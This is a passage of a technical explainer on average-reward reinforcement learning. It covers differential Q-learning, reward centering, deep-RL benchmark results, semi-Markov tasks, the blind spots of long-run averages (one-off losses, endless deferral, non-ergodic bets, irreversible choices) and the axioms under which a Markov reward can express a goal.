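3. R̄ ← R̄ + η α δ

In the machine example, every estimate starts at 0, with α = 0.1 and η = 0.5. The agent skips maintenance, earns 10 and the machine keeps working, so δ = 10. The value of skipping rises to 1 and R̄ to 0.5. The agent skips again and earns 10, but the machine breaks. This gives δ = 10 − 0.5 + 0 − 1 = 8.5, which raises the value of skipping to 1.85 and R̄ to 0.925. So far the agent has learned only that skipping earns reward. The repair gives δ = −20 − 0.925 + 1.85 − 0 = −19.075, so the value of the broken state drops to −1.91 and R̄ falls to about −0.03. The next time skipping leads to a breakdown, that −1.91 will reduce δ.

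The agent can use δ to update R̄, its estimate of the gain, even on experimental steps because δ averages zero for every action once the values are right. Skipping maintenance leads on average to −2, but by then Q(working, skip) is also −2, so δ averages zero and doesn't pull R̄ down. If R̄ is too low, δ is positive on average and pushes it up. A plain average of the rewards received would measure what the agent earns while experimenting rather than what its best policy would earn.

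Wan, Naik and Sutton proved that R̄ converges to the best achievable gain, and that always taking the highest-valued action eventually achieves it. The proof covers agents that store their values in a table. It requires a communicating task, values that are unique up to a constant, step sizes that shrink suitably, and an agent that keeps trying every action in every state, without any state-action pair becoming vanishingly rare relative to the others.

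RVI Q-learning, an earlier algorithm with a similar guarantee, is the trial-and-error version of relative value iteration. It needs a reference, such as the value of one chosen action in one chosen state. The researchers compared it with Differential Q-learning on a queuing task in which customers with priorities 1, 2, 4 and 8 ask for one of ten servers, and the agent accepts or rejects each one. Accepting every customer earns about 2.2 per step, and the best policy earns close to 2.7. Over 30 runs of 80,000 steps, both algorithms typically improved from 2.2 to about 2.6. Differential Q-learning did so across a wide range of settings. RVI Q-learning learned well with some of the 88 possible references and badly with others, apparently because the bad ones, such as states in which all ten servers are free, rarely occur. To pick a good reference, a designer would need to know in advance which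 states occur often under a good policy.

### Reward centering

Differential Q-learning suggested a way to improve discounted methods too. Naik and colleagues, in *Reward Centering*, start from a result that goes back to Blackwell in 1962. The discounted value of a state splits into three parts:

v_γ(s) = r̄/(1 − γ) + v(s) + e(s)

The first part is the same for every state, the second is the differential value, and the third shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. Only the second and third parts can help the agent choose, but the first is usually by far the largest. For the maintained machine at γ = 0.99, the working state has a value of 667.9 and the broken state 641.3, and the common part is 666.7. The values of maintaining and skipping differ by only about 2. A neural network that estimates these values to within 1% can be off by more than 6, so it could easily get the choice wrong. At γ =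 0.999, the common part is ten times larger, but the difference between maintaining and skipping has hardly changed.

Centering subtracts the estimate R̄ from each reward before the discounted update, which removes most of the common part. The machine's values at γ = 0.99 become 1.27 and −25.41, almost the same as its differential values. The update is that of differential Q-learning with γ in front of max Q(s′, ·). On a version of the queuing task, Naik and colleagues measured the values that Q-learning had learned by the end of training, in the states that the agent actually visited:

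| γ | Typical value without centering | Typical value with centering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 27 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 268 | 0.4 |
| 0.999 | 1,434 | 0.5 |

The simplest way to estimate R̄ is a running average of past rewards, but this is inaccurate when the agent learns about one policy while following another. In one experiment, an agent moved along a row of seven states. Stepping off the right end earned 7, stepping off the left end earned 1, and either way the agent returned to the middle. The policy to be evaluated moved left and right equally often and had a gain of 0.25. When the agent collected data by moving right 70% of the time, the running average settled at about 0.5. Updating R̄ with δ kept it much closer to 0.25. An error of k in R̄ causes an error of k/(1 − γ) in every value, so at γ = 0.99 the running average leaves an offset of about 25. The agent can still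 learn with such an offset, as it does in ordinary discounted methods, which in effect use R̄ = 0, but it learns more slowly.

Centering also makes it practical to change γ during training. Without centering, every change in γ shifts all the values by a large amount, and the agent has to relearn them. An agent could use a short horizon at first, when it knows little, and a longer one later. Naik and colleagues propose this as future work.

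### How the deep versions perform

The evidence so far comes mostly from small tasks. The widest test with neural networks is by Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, who added centering to four standard algorithms (DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO). They used 15 tasks with simulated robots. Five had no resets, five reset the robot when it fell or flipped over, and five let the agent decide when to reset. Each version ran ten times on each task for 1 million steps, and the score was the average of all rewards received, so fast learning counted as well as the final policy. The improvements below are measured from the score of an agent that acts at random.

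| Algorithm | Average improvement, 15 tasks | Average improvement without the swimmer |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 51% | 28% |
| TD3 | 22% | 17% |
| SAC | 158% | 7% |
| PPO | 9% | 7% |

The swimmer distorts the averages, especially for SAC, where centering made a small margin over random behaviour about 24 times as large. The second column is a better guide to what an engineer could expect, but it may still slightly overstate the benefit. The researchers reported the best setting for each version, and they tried more settings with centering (three discount factors and five step sizes for R̄) than without it (two discount factors). Centering rarely did noticeable harm, and the largest loss in the 60 comparisons was 7%.

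The running average that failed on the row of seven states also worked well here, even for the algorithms that learn about one policy while following another. The δ-based method was better overall, but the theoretical objection to the running average seems to matter less in practice than the seven-state example suggests.

Centering also greatly reduced the loss of reward at long horizons. On the humanoid task with resets after falls, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 cut the final reward by 42% to 75% without centering and by 3% to 13% with it. With centering, the algorithms could also run at γ = 1, where the uncentered versions can diverge. There they are effectively average-reward methods, and they finished 1% to 10% below their scores at γ = 0.99.

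Other deep algorithms optimise average reward directly. Adamczyk and colleagues adapted SAC, which adds a bonus for varied behaviour, by replacing its discounted values with differential ones and learning the gain alongside them. They report higher average reward on standard robot tasks than three earlier average-reward algorithms, ATRPO, APO and ARO-DDPG. The papers that introduced those three had reported gains over discounted counterparts, especially on long-horizon tasks. But outperforming these methods doesn't show that the new algorithm beats a well-tuned discounted SAC.

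### Where discounting matches or wins

In the machine example, discounting does no harm as long as γ is above 0.49. The agent maintains the machine because skipping maintenance causes a breakdown just one step later. In many practical tasks, consequences also arrive well within the horizon of an ordinary discount factor.

The robot tasks mostly fit this description. On the ten tasks with resets, the four centred algorithms give 40 comparisons between γ = 1 and γ = 0.99. In 32, the final rewards were within 10% of each other. In the other eight, the undiscounted version (γ = 1) was worse in six and better in two. With ten runs per setting, the smaller differences may be noise, but there is no sign that removing the discount improves the policy.

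Without resets, discounting often helped. Moving from γ = 0.99 to γ = 1 cut centred SAC's final reward by 54% on the humanoid standing-up task and by 48% on the four-legged walker. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu suggest that none of the algorithms solves these tasks well even at 0.99, and that a longer horizon makes them harder still to learn. When an agent cannot learn to maximise average reward directly, training it with a shorter horizon can produce a higher average reward.

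The swimmer shows the opposite problem. SAC does badly on it at the usual γ of 0.99. Adamczyk and colleagues found, over 30 runs per setting, that SAC can solve the task with careful tuning of γ, though small changes in γ spoil the result. Here the discounted method can match what the designer wants, but the designer must first search for the right horizon.

A reward designed for episodes can also stop working as intended when the task is made continuing. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) tested this with the one-legged hopper, whose standard reward includes a constant for every step. A continuing version of SAC earned a higher average reward than the episodic version in most runs, but its return per episode was below 1,000, much lower than the episodic version's. The constant discourages falling only if a fall ends the episode, and in the continuing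 task the robot restarts and keeps receiving it. When the researchers removed the constant and added a penalty for falls, the continuing version performed as well as the episodic one. Similar changes for three other robots, with penalties of 50 or 100, gave similar results.

### Actions that take different amounts of time

All of these methods count steps, but real actions vary in length. A task with such actions is called a semi-Markov decision process. If a repair to the machine takes three hours and every other step takes one, the designer wants the most reward per hour, so the gain becomes the long-run total reward divided by the long-run total time. This is (8 − 0.05 × 20)/(1 + 0.05 × 3) = 6.09 per hour with maintenance and (10 − 0.2 × 20)/(1 + 0.2 × 3) = 3.75 without it. Averaging per decision would give 6.67 and 5.00, which understates the benefit of maintenance.

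The only change to the value update is to subtract R̄τ, the average reward the agent could have earned in the τ hours the action took, so the error becomes R − R̄τ + max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a). Estimating R̄, the average reward per hour, is harder. SMART, an algorithm from 1999, divides the total reward so far by the total time elapsed, which works well if conditions stay the same but responds slowly if they change. A later version, Relaxed-SMART, gives recent experience more weight by dividing a moving average of rewards by a moving average of durations.

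Yu, Wan and Sutton (2025) proved in *Average-reward reinforcement learning in semi-Markov decision processes via relative value iteration* that a broad family of RVI Q-learning algorithms converges in these processes, requiring only that the process be weakly communicating. *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options* (2026) studies how quickly such learning converges when the agent chooses among "options", short routines that run for a random time before the agent decides again, such as driving to a depot.

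Shtossel, Shaham and colleagues (2026), in *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs*, argue that both versions of SMART can get the rate wrong when rewards and durations drift and depend on each other. They instead compute each action's reward per hour and take the harmonic mean of these rates, which is the number of rates divided by the sum of their reciprocals. They treat positive, negative and zero rates separately because the ordinary harmonic mean doesn't work when these are mixed. In their example, a car covers the same distance twice, first at 20 km/h and then at 40 km/h. Its average speed is the harmonic mean, 26.7 km/h, rather than the arithmetic mean, 30 km/h.

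The harmonic mean works in that example because the two distances are equal. Reward corresponds to distance here, and actions rarely all earn the same reward. If an agent earns 1 in the first hour and 9 in the second, it averages 5 per hour, but the harmonic mean of 1 and 9 is 1.8. The paper itself defines the objective as total reward divided by total time, and its first theorem shows that the harmonic mean equals this ratio only when rewards are uncorrelated with the time taken per unit of reward. The harmonic mean is therefore not the correct average in general, though it is sometimes a useful estimate when rewards vary widely.

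The experiments don't support the claim either. In a simulated task with two actions, the harmonic method chose the action that would be better in the long run more often than either version of SMART did, across 400 combinations of step sizes at each of 30 levels of difficulty. But at the harder levels, that action became the better one only after training had stopped (in one case at about step 4,500, when training lasted 1,000 steps), so choosing it doesn't show that the agent had estimated the rate accurately. A second experiment simulated trading on minute-by-minute Bitcoin prices from 2012 to 2025, split into 21 segments. When trades were assigned random durations, the harmonic method did no better than SMART. It won on most segments only when the durations were made to grow with the rewards.

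## What a long-run average leaves out

The gain depends only on how a policy performs in the long run, so anything that happens a finite number of times has no effect on it. This is harmless in many tasks, but it matters when the agent can do one-off damage, postpone a reward forever, or make a choice it cannot reverse. A different problem arises when gains and losses compound.

### One-off losses

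Suppose two policies for running a warehouse both earn 1 per step, but one also destroys stock worth 1,000 on the first step. After n steps, the careful policy has a total of n and the destructive one has n − 1,000. The destructive policy's average is 0.9 after 10,000 steps and 0.999 after a million. Both policies have a long-run average of exactly 1, so an agent that maximises average reward has no reason to prefer the careful one. *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems* (Jonsson, 2017) makes the general point that the long-run average fails to distinguish reward streams that a decision maker might value very differently.

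Such ties are usually broken by comparing the policies' bias, which is the differential value with its free constant fixed so that it can be compared between policies. *Average-reward model-free reinforcement learning* (2020) describes a policy's expected total reward as settling around a line whose slope is the gain and whose intercept is the bias. The careful policy has a bias of 0 and the destructive one has a bias of −1,000. A policy is bias-optimal if no policy has a higher gain from any state and no policy with the same gains has a higher bias from any state.

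Under the overtaking criterion, one policy ranks above another if its running total never falls behind the other's after some point. The careful policy passes because it stays 1,000 ahead forever. But two totals can also keep crossing. For example, a steady plan might earn 1 per step while an uneven plan earns 3 and then alternates between −2 and 4. The uneven plan is 2 ahead after every odd step and 1 behind after every even one, so neither ranks above the other. Average overtaking instead averages the lead over time, which puts the uneven plan ahead by 0.5. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (Yu and Heidt, 2026) describes average overtaking and bias optimality as closely related, and every bias-optimal policy also meets the average-overtaking test.

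Blackwell optimality is stricter than bias optimality. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it has the highest discounted return for every discount factor γ between some critical value and 1. Suppose two policies receive the same rewards, except that one receives an extra reward of 10 at step 1 and the other receives it at step 100. Their gains and biases are equal, but the earlier reward is worth more at every γ below 1, so the second policy cannot be Blackwell-optimal.

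*Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) connects these criteria in a sequence of increasingly strict standards, indexed by n. To compare two policies, we take the difference between their discounted values, divide it by (1 − γ)ⁿ, and let γ approach 1. Setting n = −1 compares gains, and n = 0 compares biases. The strictest standard requires a policy to do at least as well as every other policy for all n. *Comparing discounted and average-cost Markov Decision Processes* (2021) identifies this standard with Blackwell optimality. For the two payments, the difference is 10(1 − γ⁹⁹), which approaches 0 as γ approaches 1, so they tie at n = 0. Dividing the difference by 1 − γ gives a limit of 990, so n = 1 separates them.

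| Criterion | 1,000 destroyed at the start, or not | 10 received at step 1, or at step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | Tie | Tie |
| Bias, overtaking, average overtaking | Careful policy wins | Tie |
| Blackwell | Careful policy wins | Earlier payment wins |

All of these criteria compare gain first, so they only break ties between policies with equal gain. If the destructive policy earned 1.001 per step instead of 1, it would rank higher on every row of the table, even though it would need a million steps to make up the loss, or about 2,700 years at one step a day. A designer who wants 1,000 units of damage to outweigh a tiny permanent improvement has to specify how long the system will run or forbid the damage.

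Finding bias-optimal policies by trial and error has also been hard. In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Mahadevan (1996) found that several of the algorithms he surveyed provably maximised the gain, but none could reliably find bias-optimal policies. Yu and Heidt now have an algorithm that provably comes close to bias optimality in tasks with finitely many states. It first approximates the best achievable bias with discounted values, then solves a second average-reward problem built from that estimate. It requires knowledge of which states each action can lead to, and its experimental results are preliminary.

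### Endless deferral

Suppose an agent can take a prize or wait. The prize is worth 1 at the first step and grows by 1 at each step until the agent takes it, after which the agent earns nothing more. Taking the prize at step 10 earns 10, but taking it at step 11 earns 11. Whatever step the agent plans to take it at, one step later would earn more, yet an agent that always waits earns nothing.

Average reward cannot be used to rank these plans, because a single payment, however large, averages 0 over an endless run. Every plan has a gain of 0, including the plan never to stop. (If a new prize started to grow each time the agent took one, taking each prize after n steps would earn n every n steps, an average of 1 for any n.) The bias does rank the plans, because it equals the expected total reward when the gain is 0, so stopping at step n has a bias of n. But there is no highest n, so no plan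 has the highest bias. A bias-optimal policy always exists in a task with finitely many states and actions, but this task has infinitely many states, one for each size of prize.

Discounting does determine when to stop. The prize at step n is worth nγⁿ⁻¹, and waiting one more step multiplies this by γ(n + 1)/n, so waiting increases the value only while n is below γ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, steps 9 and 10 tie for best, at 3.87. At γ = 0.99, steps 99 and 100 tie, at 36.97. The prize is the same in both cases, so the difference in stopping time comes entirely from γ. Stopping at step 99 or 100 is correct if the agent has a 1% chance of losing the prize at each step. Otherwise, a deadline would also set the stopping time and make the designer's choice visible.

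Philosophers have studied the same structure. In 1983 John Pollock described EverBetter wine, which keeps improving for as long as its immortal owner leaves it in the bottle. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, cite it alongside a puzzle of their own. A man in Purgatory can spend tomorrow in Hell in exchange for two later days in Heaven. He gets the same offer every evening, before any of his days in Heaven have begun, and he always accepts. After k days he has earned 2k days in Heaven, but he spends eternity in Hell. They argue that his mistake was to judge each offer without considering which later offers he would accept.

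Their harder case, Satan's Apple, doesn't depend on that mistake. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat as many as she likes, but if she eats infinitely many, she loses her place in the Garden, which matters more to her than any amount of apple. She is better off eating each piece, whatever she does with the others. If she eats finitely many others, one more does no harm, and if she eats infinitely many others, she loses the Garden anyway. So she eats every piece and loses her place in the Garden.

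The proposed resolution depends on how Eve makes her decision. If she chooses the whole set of pieces at once, the argument for taking each piece is invalid. With finitely many possible sets, one of them must be best, and it must include every piece that is always worth taking. With infinitely many, there may be no best set, so she doesn't have to take any particular piece. She can take a million pieces and stop, even though a million and one would have been better. Arntzenius and colleagues accept this, and argue that in such cases theory can be used to rank the choices but not to select one.

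If Eve instead decides piece by piece, she needs a way to bind herself to a plan. An ordinary resolution to stop at a million won't work, because when she gets there, one more piece still looks better. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that if she cannot bind herself and her present choice does not influence later ones, she is rational to take every piece, and she loses the Garden because she cannot commit. Their defence relies on the principle that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that this principle has surprising implications elsewhere in decision theory and suggests rejecting it. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* attributes the problem to a jump at infinity, where the limit of a sequence of improving choices is much worse than the choices leading up to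 it. It considers binding among other solutions and concludes that if they all fail, so do "money pump" arguments, which treat an agent's openness to exploitation as proof that its preferences are irrational.

Meacham's objection is more useful to a designer, who usually cares whether the agent ends up in Hell, not whether each of its steps was defensible. A designer can also often supply the missing commitment by fixing the agent's policy in advance, but the commitment has to be very reliable. Arntzenius and colleagues note that if Eve has even a one-in-ten-million independent chance of taking each later piece, she will almost surely take infinitely many. The random actions that learning agents use to explore would therefore send Eve to Hell. They would help in the growing-prize task, though, because an agent with a 1% chance of accidentally taking the prize at each step will stop after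 100 steps on average.

In the procrastination paradox, agents keep waiting even though waiting gains them nothing. There is one agent for each time step, and each scores 1 if it or any later agent presses a button. An agent that can prove that a later one will press has no need to press. If each agent trusts the next to follow the same rule, no one presses. *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, includes the reply that this reasoning has a chain of steps but no base case. If every chain of successors ends, as in a finite universe or with a countdown that the first agent builds in, someone presses the button. A small penalty for delay also works here, since the prize doesn't grow. It also works for a growing prize with a cap, because the cap removes the reason to wait, but without a penalty nothing makes the agent collect.

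### One history or the average of many

The next problem comes from the expected value in the definition of the gain. An agent starts with 100 and can bet any fraction of its wealth on repeated tosses of a fair coin. The amount it bets grows by 50% on heads and shrinks by 40% on tails. If it bets everything each round, its expected wealth grows by 5% per round. After two rounds it has 225, 90, 90 or 36, with equal probability. The average is 110.25, but three of the four histories end below 100.

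One heads and one tails together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so along almost every long history wealth shrinks by about 5% per round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949). After 100 rounds, the expected wealth is about 13,150, but the median is about 0.52. More than half of that expected value comes from histories with at least 71 heads, which occur about once in 60,000 runs.

| Fraction bet each round | Growth of expected wealth per round | Long-run growth of one history per round | Median wealth after 100 rounds |
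|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.25% | 0.62% | 186 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 0% | 100 |
| 100% | 5% | −5.1% | 0.52 |

A process is ergodic if the average over many parallel runs equals the average over time along a single run, and this bet is not ergodic. *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011) attributes the difference to which limit is taken first. Taking infinitely many runs first gives the expected value, while taking infinitely many rounds first gives the growth rate of a single history. Ole Peters and his collaborators argue that a gambler who lives through only one history should use the growth rate and accept a gamble if that rate is positive. Betting 25% gives the highest growth rate in this game.

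Baumann, Noorani and colleagues apply the argument to learning agents in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026). PPO, a standard algorithm, learned a less disastrous strategy than betting everything, but its wealth still shrank. They point out that using average reward doesn't solve the problem, because the gain takes the expected value before averaging over time. If the reward is the change in wealth, betting everything still looks best.

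Most of the tasks discussed so far don't have this problem. Baumann and colleagues prove that the two averages agree in the long run if a task has finitely many states and the policy settles into a single set of them without a fixed cycle. Among the exceptions, they list a robot that has to cover as much distance as possible, because its total distance keeps growing. But the two averages still agree if the reward is the distance covered in each step and the robot's speed doesn't depend on how far it has already walked. Unlimited growth makes the averages differ when it compounds, as money does.

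Economists usually analyse such bets with expected utility theory, in which the agent maximises the expected value of some function of its final wealth. Samuelson (1971), in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, argued against the idea that maximising growth is a good approximation to this in long sequences of bets. As Ross (1999) summarises the dispute, a growth maximiser will, with probability one, eventually outperform anyone who follows a significantly different strategy, but Samuelson thought this kind of convergence too weak to dictate anyone's choice. Someone who values every unit of wealth equally should bet everything every round for any fixed number of rounds, because for them the rare enormous wins outweigh the losses.

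Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, analyses the choice between a risky and a safe investment. An agent that maximises growth puts a fraction (μ − r)/σ² of its wealth into the risky one, where μ − r is the extra expected return and σ is the volatility. Under a standard family of utility functions, the best fraction is this number divided by the investor's risk aversion. The two fractions are equal only when risk aversion is 1, which corresponds to logarithmic utility. With an extra return of 5% and a volatility of 20%, the growth maximiser borrows money to invest 125% of its wealth, while an investor with a risk aversion of 3 invests 42%.

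The two sides agree on the mathematics. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018), which defends the ergodicity approach, matches growth maximisation to linear utility when gains add up and to logarithmic utility when they multiply. They disagree over whether the dynamics of wealth can justify a particular utility function. Toda calls the approach pseudoscience on the grounds that it makes few testable predictions about how people behave and does not handle an investor who also earns and spends. These are serious objections to a theory of economics, but they matter less to a designer, who is choosing a goal rather than predicting one.

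The designer's choice should depend on whether losses in one run can be made up elsewhere. If 1,000 agents play the game separately and share their money equally after every round, the pool grows at close to 5% per round, and betting everything makes sense. A single agent with a single account can't share its losses this way, and even a strategy that maximises its growth may be too risky. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, says this strategy maximises median wealth and reaches large goals fast, but warns that it can require extremely large bets. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* adds that when risk is high, the strategy can take a very long time to outperform others.

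If growth is the goal and the designer knows that wealth compounds, the designer can simply use the change in the logarithm of wealth as the reward. Its long-run average is the growth rate, so ordinary average-reward methods will find the 25% bet. When the dynamics are unknown, Baumann and colleagues describe three options. An agent can learn a suitable transformation from data, mix an estimate of the growth rate into its objective, or train on many repetitions of the bet within one episode so that the effects compound. All three improved on standard training in the coin game, but researchers have tried them only on fairly simple tasks. In *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023), the learned transformation helped an agent balance a pole on a cart slightly better. On a simulated reaching arm, only the agent with the transformation learned a successful policy.

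### Choices that the agent cannot reverse

Baumann and colleagues also give the example of a delivery robot that earns 100 per delivery and loses 1 per step. The direct route takes 10 steps but goes through a crowd, where someone destroys the robot on 1% of trips. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns about 89 per trip on average and the safe one 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually.

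Average reward over an endless run correctly ranks the safe route higher. The safe route has a gain of 4 per step, while the direct route has a gain of 0 because the robot eventually stops earning reward. Discounting wrongly ranks the direct route higher unless γ is above about 0.9992. At γ = 0.99, the direct route has a value of about 770 and the safe route about 350.

But a real safe route also carries some risk. If it destroys the robot once in a million trips, both routes have a gain of 0 and the average cannot rank them, even though the robot can expect to earn about 80 million on the safe route and 8,900 on the direct one. The designer then has to compare total reward, or equivalently the bias. Any repeated chance of permanent failure, however small, therefore lowers the average as much as certain failure would, while a one-off loss of any finite size leaves it unchanged.

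Other irreversible choices leave the agent running, but in a worse place. Yu and Heidt mention a robot that goes down a slope too steep to climb back up. A task with one-way moves like this is not communicating, and the best gain the agent can still reach may depend on what it has already done.

An agent that knows the task can deal with this by choosing actions in two stages. At each state, it first keeps only the actions that preserve the best reachable gain, then chooses among those using rewards and differential values. Suppose a robot can earn 2 per step on a ledge, or jump down for an immediate reward of 1,000,000 and earn 1 per step from then on. The first stage rules out the jump, however large the immediate reward is. The designer might still prefer the jump, since the total reward from staying takes about a million steps to catch up.

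If the robot doesn't know the task, it can find out what lies below only by jumping. The convergence proof for Differential Q-learning requires constant experimenting, which guarantees that the robot eventually jumps. If it makes an experimental jump with probability 1% per step, it has a 99% chance of being at the bottom after 459 steps. It may then learn the best policy for the bottom perfectly, but it can no longer achieve the gain it could have had on the ledge.

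Yu and Heidt's basic algorithm handles one-way moves by splitting the task into regions within which the agent can always get back to where it was. It learns the best gain in each region separately, then determines whether the agent should stay there or leave. They prove that it converges to the best achievable gain from every starting state. But it must be given the possible moves in advance, and because one run may never visit all the regions that matter, it may need data from several runs, which a simulator can provide but a single robot on a real ledge cannot.

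Some safe learning methods let the agent explore only states from which it can return. This protects it from traps, but it also keeps the agent on the ledge, where the reward is 2 per step, even if the reward at the bottom of the slope is 3.

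## Which endless goals a reward can express

A designer usually starts with a goal in words, such as "keep every shelf stocked", and has to find a reward that expresses it. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed that such a reward always exists. According to his reward hypothesis, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward.

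*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives five conditions that a goal must meet for a reward to express it, and some sensible goals don't meet them.

### Goals as preferences over histories

Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a set of preferences over histories. A history is a finite record of what the agent observed and did. Because outcomes are often uncertain, the preferences also cover lotteries, which give each of several histories some probability. The environment is not part of the goal, since it affects what can happen but not what the designer wants. One policy ranks above another if, from some step onwards, the designer always prefers the lottery over histories that it has produced so far. (This is like the overtaking comparison, with preferences instead of running totals.)

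Four of the conditions, or axioms, come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility:

- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** a designer who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Independence:** if A is better than B, then a 30% chance of A is better than a 30% chance of B, as long as the other 70% is the same in both cases. The same holds for any other percentage.
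- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences meet these conditions exactly when each history h has a utility u(h) such that the designer always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The designer can then use the change in utility at each step as the agent's reward. But this reward may depend on the whole history, which grows forever in an endless task. Ordinary algorithms need a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

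### Where the discount factor comes from

The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, makes a Markov reward possible. Let t be a single step, and let t·A be that step followed by lottery A. For each step t, the axiom requires a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that the designer's preference for t·A over t·B is γ(t) times as strong as the preference for A over B.

Bowling and colleagues explain what it means for γ(t) to always be 1. If two histories are equally likely and an extra step has to come before one of them, the designer doesn't mind which one it delays, even if one is much better than the other.

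For example, a courier robot might be equally likely to have a good day worth 10 or a poor day worth 2, and a trip to the charger has a reward of −1. With γ = 1, the expected value is (−1 + 10)/2 + 2/2 = 5.5 if the robot charges only before a good day, and (−1 + 2)/2 + 10/2 = 5.5 if it charges only before a poor day. With γ = 0.9, the values are 5.0 and 5.4, so the designer would rather delay the poor day.

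Preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there are a Markov reward r and a discount γ such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

To prove the equation, we set the empty history's utility to 0 and apply the axiom to h and the empty history. This gives u(t·h) − u(t) = γ(t) u(h), which becomes the equation when we call u(t) the reward for step t.

The designer's attitude to delay therefore determines the kind of task. If γ(t) is the same number below 1 at every step, the goal is a discounted return. If γ(t) is 0 at certain steps, the task is episodic, because nothing after such a step adds to the value of what came before. If γ(t) is always 1, the designer compares running totals of reward. The policy with the higher gain, or long-run average reward, eventually has the higher total, and if the gains are equal, the policy with the higher bias does.

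### Sensible goals that break the axioms

Completeness is demanding when a goal combines different kinds of value. Bowling and colleagues describe an autonomous taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Its reward has to put all three on one scale, even in situations the designer has never thought about. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that some values, possibly happiness and justice, may have no common scale. A reward can express indifference between two options, but not an inability to compare them. Someone who is indifferent will choose either option if it is slightly improved, while someone who can't compare them may still be unable to choose.

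Some ordinary limits violate independence. Suppose a courier firm wants to make as many deliveries as possible while keeping the expected number of damaged parcels to at most 2 per hour. Method A makes 10 deliveries an hour and damages 1 parcel, while method B makes 14 and damages 3, so only A is allowed. Now suppose the firm uses one of these methods half the time and a slow method, which makes 4 deliveries an hour and damages 1 parcel, the other half. The hourly average is 7 deliveries and 1 damaged parcel with A, and 9 deliveries and 2 damaged parcels with B. Both mixtures are allowed, so the firm now prefers the one with B. A reward could instead include a fixed penalty for each damaged parcel, but this would change the firm's goal.

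People's choices also violate independence. In the Allais paradox, many people prefer a guaranteed million to a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The second pair is the first with an 89% chance of one million removed from both options, so independence requires anyone who prefers the guaranteed million to prefer the 11% chance of one million too.

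A strict priority violates continuity. Suppose a designer wants no risk of injury and, subject to that, as many deliveries as possible. Ten safe deliveries are better than nine, and nine are better than an injury. But no gamble between ten safe deliveries and an injury is exactly as good as nine safe deliveries, since even a tiny risk of injury makes the gamble worse. A reward can't express this priority, because under any reward some number of deliveries would make up for a small risk of injury.

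The fifth axiom rules out goals in which the past reverses the ranking of possible futures, because multiplying a preference by γ(t) can weaken or remove it but can't reverse it. Someone might prefer 100 today to 110 tomorrow, but prefer 110 in 101 days to 100 in 100 days. Adding the same 100-day wait to both options reverses the choice. The goal "refuel exactly once" has the same problem, because a future with one fuel stop is better than a future with none before the car has refuelled, but worse afterwards.

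Bowling and colleagues also discuss goals that penalise risk. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. The designer scores each policy by its mean total minus λ times the variance. Always choosing 1 scores 1.5 − 0.25λ. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, so it scores 1 and is better when λ is above 2. But this policy requires the agent to remember the first reward. They attribute this problem to the fifth axiom and fix it by adding the first reward to the state.

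This fix lets a reward pick out the right policy, but it doesn't reproduce the whole goal. At λ = 4, a certain total of 2 scores 2, a certain total of 1 scores 1, and an even chance of the two scores only 0.5. Replacing a certain total of 1 with an even chance of 1 or 2 therefore lowers the score, even though 2 scores higher than 1. This violates independence no matter what the state contains.

The theorem shows which preferences a Markov reward can express, but it doesn't show that every sensible goal satisfies the axioms. For example, many designers would defend a strict ban on risk, which violates them.

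### Goals defined by behaviour

An earlier paper, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), started from policies instead of histories. It let the designer state a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of runs of a fixed length. For each of the three, it proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express. One example is the task of having a robot on a grid always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

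A smaller example shows why. Suppose a warehouse robot alternates between aisles X and Y and should turn the same way in both, to be predictable. "Always left" and "always right" are both acceptable, but the two mixed policies, which turn left in one aisle and right in the other, are not. A policy's value is the sum of what it earns in each aisle. Each pair of policies includes each turn in each aisle once, so both pairs have the same total value. The acceptable policies therefore can't both be better than the mixed ones. This holds for both discounted and average reward. The only solution is to remember the previous turn and penalise a change.

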